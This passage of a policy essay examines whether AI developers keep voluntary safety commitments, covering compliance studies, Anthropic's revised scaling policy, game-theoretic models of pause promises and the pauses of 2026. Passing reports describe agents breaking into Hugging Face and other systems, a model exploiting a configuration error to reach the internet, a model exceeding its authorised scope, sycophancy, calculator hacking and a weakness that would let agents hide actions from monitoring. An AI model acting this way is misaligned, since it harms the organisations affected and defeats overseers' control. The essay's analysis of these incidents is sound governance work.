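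He is right about the main clause, but the accord's closing sentence is firmer, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The bigger difficulty is what "this" refers to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, so a company can keep its word whether its controls are excellent or rather poor.

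The deadlines the White House announced on 3 December 2026 include 31 December for the external auditor and 31 January 2027 for the minimum standards for internal controls. CNA reports that the companies also agreed to form the internal team and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. By 31 January, they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance, which is weaker than agreeing to do so.

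These dates are the easiest part of the accord to check, because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a simple matter of fact. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is a little odd, because at first they may have to judge controls by each company's own idea of a good one. This could still turn out well if the companies let the auditors help write the standards.

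In December, the White House also described the controls as preventing access to systems in "unexpected" ways, whereas the word in the accord is "unintended". If a developer expects its agents to try to escape from a test, an escape would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The change in wording may be accidental, but an auditor would need to know which word applies.

### Precise promises about unknown dangers

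The best argument for vague wording is that nobody can write exact rules for a danger they have not seen. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in making models safer. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step.

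Anthropic's first policy partly supports this argument. It required a sixfold safety margin so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence anyway. Nobody knew how to measure the margin, although the number had looked rigorous. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of version 3.0 of the policy.

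Critics reply that outsiders cannot check a vague promise. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky objects that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall adds that companies can define safety for themselves and that the accord sets no consequences for a breach. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Anthropic concedes part of this point about its own industry-wide recommendations, acknowledging that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

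Precise wording also lets people spot mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that "progress" could mean either gains in what AI can do or gains in researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. Its July policy gives the arithmetic: if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so two years' progress in one would mean 81-fold growth. Outsiders can follow this calculation, though Anthropic still has to judge whether AI caused the acceleration.

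Critics and defenders are each right about a different part of a promise. A developer can commit to a precise method of searching for dangers that it can't yet describe precisely. It could promise, for example, to have each new model answer a million recent conversations before release, look for any bad behaviour that was absent or much rarer in the previous model, and publish every kind that appears more than ten times. OpenAI forecast that calculator hacking would appear in 17 of every million GPT-5.4 replies, which was far below the actual rate but would still have exceeded that threshold.

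Such a promise would still miss very rare failures and effects that appear only when many people use a system. It would also not specify what the developer should do about a strange result for which no threshold has been set. A company could decide this in advance too, for example by letting a few people outside the product team delay any release for two weeks while staff investigate. OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, and a two-week delay would have given staff enough time to write a test for sycophancy.

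## Have developers done what they promised?

A carefully worded commitment helps only if the company keeps it. Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of whether the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and answered each one for every company. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of them scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest. They blame many of the disagreements on the commitments' vague wording.

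OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, Google at 77 per cent and Microsoft at 73 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was 53 per cent in the version of the paper that lists every score, and 52 per cent in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

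The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent according to both abstracts. The detailed table implies an average of 23 per cent because it shows full marks for Palantir, which is scored as zero in the abstracts' figure. Most of the sixteen companies scored zero either way.

### How one score arises

One indicator measures whether a company's red-teaming covered all five kinds of danger on the White House list, including the effects of tool use and a model's ability to copy itself. Each indicator is worth either one point or zero, so a company that covered four of the five got zero.

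Google's technical report on its Gemini models described red-teaming for a broad range of risks, including weapons and societal harms, but not for the effects of tool use. Google therefore scored zero on one of the three red-teaming indicators. It passed the other two, which concern testing by a company's own staff and by outsiders, so it got 67 per cent for the red-teaming commitment. Amazon scored zero on the same indicator because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it tested for self-copying or tool use, and Microsoft scored zero because its tests left out self-copying.

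Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. OpenAI's system card for o1 covered the whole list. The researchers justify Anthropic's point less fully, mentioning weapons, national security, and trust and safety but not tool use or self-copying. Elsewhere, though, they credit Anthropic with reporting tests for self-copying.

The dangers that Google, Amazon and Microsoft left out can arise from a model's own actions, without a malicious user. The Hugging Face breach was a harm of this kind. It happened at OpenAI, which had passed the indicator, so a company can test for a danger on the list and still be unprepared for it.

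### What a point does and doesn't show

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The low score for model weights therefore doesn't show whether companies protect their weights badly or protect them well and sensibly keep the details secret. A few signatories also hardly develop models, so they have little to protect. But at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

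Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, the highest average for any commitment, partly because companies whose models produced neither got full marks by default. The eight companies whose models did produce sound or images averaged 84 per cent.

A company may also earn a point for something it would have done without the promise. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To make the effect of a promise clearer, they recommend that companies report, six months after making it, what they have done to fulfil it and which of those things they would not have done otherwise.

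Finally, a company could earn a point with a fairly weak effort. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked at the same commitments after one year. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded important ones such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All three later got the point for including AI systems in such a scheme.

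The two checks disagree about whether OpenAI's scheme covered problems with the company's models. Transformer reported in 2024 that it did not, whereas Wang and colleagues judged that it did and gave OpenAI the point. They cite an OpenAI page from 2023, so a later change to the scheme probably doesn't explain the disagreement. If careful outsiders can't agree on whether a company has kept such a simple promise, the company is under little pressure to do more.

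### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from early 2025, lists ten of the original sixteen signatories as having published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was only a draft.

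IBM had summarised how it already managed AI but had not set out a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published a framework.

Four companies joined the commitments after the Seoul summit. By the February 2025 deadline, one of them, the start-up Magic, had a framework, but 01.AI, Minimax and Nvidia had none. Nvidia published one later that year. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one ten months after the deadline.

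Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) concluded that just six of the sixteen companies had fulfilled every part by the deadline. Meta and xAI were not among the six, although both had published something. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project is a watchdog, so it may grade strictly.

This record is mixed, but it is better evidence that a promise can change conduct than most of the White House scores. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no such framework when they promised one, and each had one by around the deadline. They might have written one anyway, perhaps because they expected new laws to require it. But the promise set a fixed date, and anyone could see whether they had met it.

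### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Anyone could use it for free, but Google did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company regarded the release as experimental.

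Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken its promises. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than earlier ones. In Seoul, it had also agreed to publicly report its models' capabilities and limitations.

According to the news site Howays (2025), Google published an eight-page model card with only brief information on safety tests 22 days after releasing the model, and a fuller 17-page document on 28 April.

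In an open letter published by PauseAI that August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they objected that the company had released the model without key safety information. They also asked Google to set a timetable for its future safety reports. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, check the company's models and had checked Gemini 2.5.

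Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads it. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies commit to reporting on their models but not to a date, so on a literal reading Google kept the promise, though late. But when a report is late, people using the model have to guess about its risks in the meantime, however accurate the report turns out to be. A safety report is most useful on the day a model becomes available, when outsiders can still warn people about a risk or notice that a test is missing.

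Google had opened the model to the public, so the "experimental" label is a weak excuse for postponing the report. The excuse would be reasonable if Google had given the model only to a few hundred testers. If the label is enough to justify a delay, a developer can postpone any report by calling the model experimental.

Google's reply did not quite address the lawmakers' complaint, which was that the public couldn't check how thoroughly the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly before March, and nothing in the dispute shows that the model was dangerous. Journalists noticed the missing report within about nine days, and their questions may have led Google to publish it sooner, but nobody outside the company could require it to do so.

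### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Five of the companies also answered the institute's questionnaire: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades for each area, and averaged the six areas to get an overall grade:

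| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These grades measure safety practice in general, and only a few of the indicators concern promises. One of those few is whether companies have followed the Seoul commitments. Other indicators cover a company's work for the military, its models' results on public safety tests, and whether it has endorsed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. A company could therefore keep every promise and still get a poor grade. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so their grades are weak evidence of whether companies keep their word.

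The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of its seven reviewers runs an advocacy group that calls for AI regulation. Other experts might have graded more generously, though that doesn't make these grades wrong. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. By contrast, anyone can look up the reason for each of the 480 scores in the White House study and dispute it.

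Like that study, the index relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful and can't assess how well companies protect their model weights.

The index reports that Z.ai still had no published safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline, and it recommends that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full one. It also finds that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding.

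The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use began. Axios covered the index on 7 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. The institute had not predicted the breach, but it had noticed that OpenAI was checking for danger too late.

### Which promises companies keep

The single indicators in the White House study show the differences between promises more clearly than the totals do. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for some of them at every company and for one at none:

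| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share non-public safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team with outside experts | 8 |
| Report tests for severe dangers | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing, such as red-teaming | 5 |
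| Red-team for every danger on the list | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Give the trust and safety team resources and authority | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep and that they had their own reasons to keep. For example, describing a model's abilities helps to sell it. Companies could fulfil the promise to join a forum with little more than membership of a consortium that the US government had set up, and Wang and colleagues were not sure that members shared any sensitive information there.

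Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a study of public documents will always find more evidence for promises that companies keep in public. If all sixteen companies had privately shared their worst test results with the government, the table would look the same. The promises to publish reports are the exception, because companies can only keep them in public. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of trying to make them misbehave. This difference is the best evidence in the study that companies keep convenient promises more often than awkward ones, even if some of the models were too weak for the original promise to cover them.

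Low cost alone doesn't ensure that companies keep a promise, however. Large companies could easily afford to teach the public about AI, but none earned the point for doing so. The criteria were strict, and Microsoft's video series with the comedian Trevor Noah didn't meet them because it was a one-off. Customers and investors also seem unlikely to complain if a company neglects this promise.

Apart from public education, the record is weakest on thorough testing and on promises to let others see a company's problems or act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government because they agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release. Google and Inflection got the point for their trust and safety teams, Google because its team reviews products before launch.

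These promises would also be the most useful against a harm that nobody had listed, because they don't depend on a threshold. OpenAI, the highest scorer, was one of the 14 companies that scored no points for giving their safety teams that authority. Four months after the study's cut-off date, it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers had doubts.

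## Does a promise survive when keeping it costs a company its lead?

Publishing a report or joining a forum gives a company's rivals almost no advantage, but pausing lets them catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promised at some point to stop if a model became too dangerous, and all four have since weakened that promise. In 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI also held back work even though no specific promise required it.

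### A game between two companies

Suppose two developers have each promised not to train a stronger model until their safeguards are ready. Each must decide whether to keep or drop the promise without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are made up, and they count only what the companies care about, leaving out any harm to the public.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival drops its promise |
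|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 3 each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| Company drops its promise | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 each |

If the rival keeps its promise, the company gets 4 by dropping its own and only 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its promise, the company gets 1 by dropping its own and nothing by keeping it. Dropping is therefore better by 1 whatever the rival does. The rival's managers can make the same calculation, so both companies drop their promises and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

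Dropping the promise gains a company exactly 1, so an expected penalty of more than 1 makes keeping it the better choice. If the chance of detection is only 25 per cent, the penalty itself has to exceed 4, which is everything a company earns from a successful breach. The penalty could be a legal fine, lost customers or the resignation of engineers.

Companies that compete for years can also punish a breach later. Suppose the game repeats without end, and each company keeps its promise until it sees a breach, then drops it for good. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let *w* be the weight it puts on each round relative to the one before. Its later losses then add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which equals or exceeds the gain of 1 when *w* is at least 1/3. Cooperation can therefore last even between fairly impatient companies.

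This assumes that the rival sees the breach immediately. If the breach stays hidden for four rounds, the cheat gains 1 four times before losing anything, and cooperation holds only if *w*⁴ is at least 1/3, so *w* must be at least about 0.76. Even an inspector with only a one in four chance of noticing the breach in each round would lower the required *w* to 1/(1 + 2 × 0.25), or about 0.67.

Most companies are easily that patient. If a round lasts three months and a company discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, *w* is about 0.97. AI developers may be different, because some think the game could end with one company taking a permanent lead, perhaps by automating its own research. If a company sees a 30 per cent chance of that in each round, *w* falls to about 0.68. That is high enough to sustain the promise if rivals see a breach immediately, but too low if the breach stays hidden for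 four rounds. The prospect of a permanent lead also makes cheating worth more than 4.

Releases are public, so rivals can fairly easily check whether a company has kept a promise about them. Training happens inside data centres, and rivals may not learn for months that a company went ahead with it. A promise to pause training is therefore much more believable if someone with access to the company can tell outsiders whether training has stopped.

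The game's punishment is also awkward for AI, because a company punishes its rival by abandoning its own safeguards, which puts the public at greater risk from both companies.

### Two views of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams make no promises. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it finds that as bad as a disaster.

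If two teams know each other's skill, the leader's best choice of safety is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

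Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also increases as teams learn more about everyone's capabilities.

The effect of inspection depends on what it reveals. A company may hurry if it learns that a rival's model is nearly as good as its own, but it can wait if it learns that the rival has stopped training as promised. A good inspector would therefore report whether a company was keeping its promise and reveal as little as possible about its model.

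Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), because they looked for ways to change the payoffs. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another to do so, and if they have a lot to gain from cooperating and a lot to lose if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, and gains little by exploiting others' restraint.

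Trust makes no difference in the single round of the game above, because each company does better by dropping its promise whatever the rival does. But suppose customers avoid a company that breaks its word, so that dropping the promise while the rival keeps its own yields 2 instead of 4. Each company then does best by copying the other, and is better off keeping its promise if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A public promise can then help without any punishment, by making each company more confident that the other will keep its promise.

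### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as an attempt to change developers' incentives. The company hoped that if it went first, other developers would compete to have better safeguards, in what it called a "race to the top".

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined the second and third in detail but left the fourth and higher levels mostly undefined, because it did not yet know what much stronger models would need. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures.

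*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how an exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) widened. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Under the second version, it was enough that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

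Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons.

The evidence about danger had turned out to be ambiguous. As with Claude Opus 4, quick tests of biological knowledge could not settle whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model reached a threshold, but such ambiguous evidence would not persuade anyone.

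Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers and concluded that meeting it was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add a reason related to honesty. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have immediately required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise can distort a company's judgement in this way even if nobody there intends to cheat, particularly when the test results can be disputed.

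Anthropic says the promise had by then pushed staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Parts of the idea also became law. Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards, and Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a comparable cost.

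### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause if required, which it believed would put less careful developers in the lead. It could keep the promise on paper and use the way out, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding very little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the third option, although their first reaction had been rather negative.

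They still thought something had been lost, because people notice when a company pauses to keep a public promise. Releasing a system after reporting that its risk is unacceptable would not have the same effect. They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought a pause very likely.

thezvi agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but insists that Anthropic did break it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. When one critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic had not read it. After version 3.0, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that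 the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

This is a weak defence, because people who want to know when a company will pause also want to know whether it will. But Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and thezvi mostly want the company to face consequences for having made the promise. The game supports their view. When no law requires a pause, damage to a company's reputation is most of the penalty for skipping it, and if people forgive every breach that comes with a reasonable explanation, very little will enforce the next promise.

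Anthropic has lost some trust, but a financial cost is hard to find. Its initial public offering on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most of any in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The most important change may be the order of steps. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. In the repeated game, two companies that each keep their promise until they see a breach can cooperate indefinitely, but two that each wait for the other to go first will never start, even if both would be glad to cooperate.

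Anthropic has committed to keep its existing protections whatever others do, but its strongest safeguards depend on its being well ahead of its competitors. This "clear lead" condition makes sense in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a bigger lead allows a team to be safer.

### Clauses about competitors

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a provision to its own framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

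A clause like this could work as a threat, as it does in the repeated game, if competitors would dislike a less careful OpenAI. It would not deter a company that cares only about market share. If several companies' frameworks contain such clauses, one reckless release by a developer outside them could also give all those companies grounds to relax their commitments.

Google DeepMind and Meta have done the same, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who found that some of the four companies had made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do. The institute also notes that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Even an unconditional promise to pause would be easy to break under those arrangements, because the people deciding whether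 to keep it would also be responsible for the company's growth.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than OpenAI's wording, which rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk, although OpenAI itself would make that judgment.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work several times in 2026, so competition had not made restraint impossible.

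After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting tests also stops a developer from learning what its models can do, but some of these tests had themselves caused harm.

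OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

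All these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the companies had reasons for them besides their promises. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has to consider lawsuits and investigations, and might well pause for a fortnight even if it had made no promises.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September 2026, said that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company gave up the product because of its own test results, before the public could use it. However, the summer's incidents had already shown OpenAI what a model that exceeds its authority can do.

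Anthropic says that it also acted before any harm when it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

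Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gives up almost half of it. Anthropic has probably lost less than that, because smaller experiments continue in the meantime. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. It also reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

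The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In April, thezvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. It is debatable whether a six-week delay counts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at some near-term disadvantage to itself and sometimes doesn't.

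Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier case. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company accepted a competitive loss months before the Hugging Face breach made caution popular.

These decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to fall behind, such as by pausing for a year. The known training pauses lasted from less than two weeks to about six weeks, and Anthropic apparently still had some lead after holding back Mythos.

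### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately.

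On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

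A company gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace, and even one that meant to cheat would want its competitors to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay calling for slower progress. That wasn't necessarily hypocritical, because he hadn't called for a halt, but neither he nor the others had said how much progress should slow.

The proposals became more specific on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article, lists Amodei's suggestions for a US law: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.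 Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. During that time, according to Tech Trenches, the company won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants a law that makes everyone wait at least four times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait alone, which is roughly how a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would behave.

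David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that they can afford and smaller ones can't. His objection has some force, because an audit costs much the same whether a company earns $100 million or $50 billion. But a company that wanted to escape the race would call for the same regulation as one that wanted to shut out smaller competitors, so nobody can infer a company's motive from the call alone. A law that applied only to the most powerful models would remove much of the disagreement. Companies may also need a government's help to slow down together, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

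In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, objects that Amodei's plan is too small. He thinks that making the risks very low would take many years of slower progress. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei regards a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

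Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make a powerful system safe. A company with a modest lead can do the extra work alone if six weeks is enough, but if it takes ten years, a promise by one company or a law in one country is nearly irrelevant.

### Who can see that a company has paused?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. A rival deciding whether to slow down as well is therefore playing the version of the game in which a breach stays hidden.

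The newsletter also mentions a partial remedy from outside AI policy, which is the legal risk of making a false statement in a prospectus. It reports that Anthropic's October prospectus, filed before the company sold its shares, disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because of that legal risk, the writer, who is otherwise scornful of the whole exercise, accepts that the company really did delay something.

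Employees are another source of information, since hundreds of people at a large developer would notice if a training run restarted early. The July statement suggests that many of them would care. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. But an employee who speaks out may lose a very well-paid job, and rivals would have to decide whether to believe an anonymous complaint.

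Evaluators who work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, would have less to lose, as long as the company could not dismiss them or edit their reports. They could confirm that a training run had stopped without publishing anything about the model itself. In an outside pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

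## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Self-regulation can succeed in two ways. It can get companies to meet an established standard, such as keeping solvents out of a river, or it can help them notice a danger that no standard mentions. Researchers have measured some of the results in other industries, but nearly all of their measurements concern established standards. These measurements are therefore a better guide to whether AI developers will run the tests they have promised than to whether those tests will find anything unexpected.

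### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of US chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government already distrusted.

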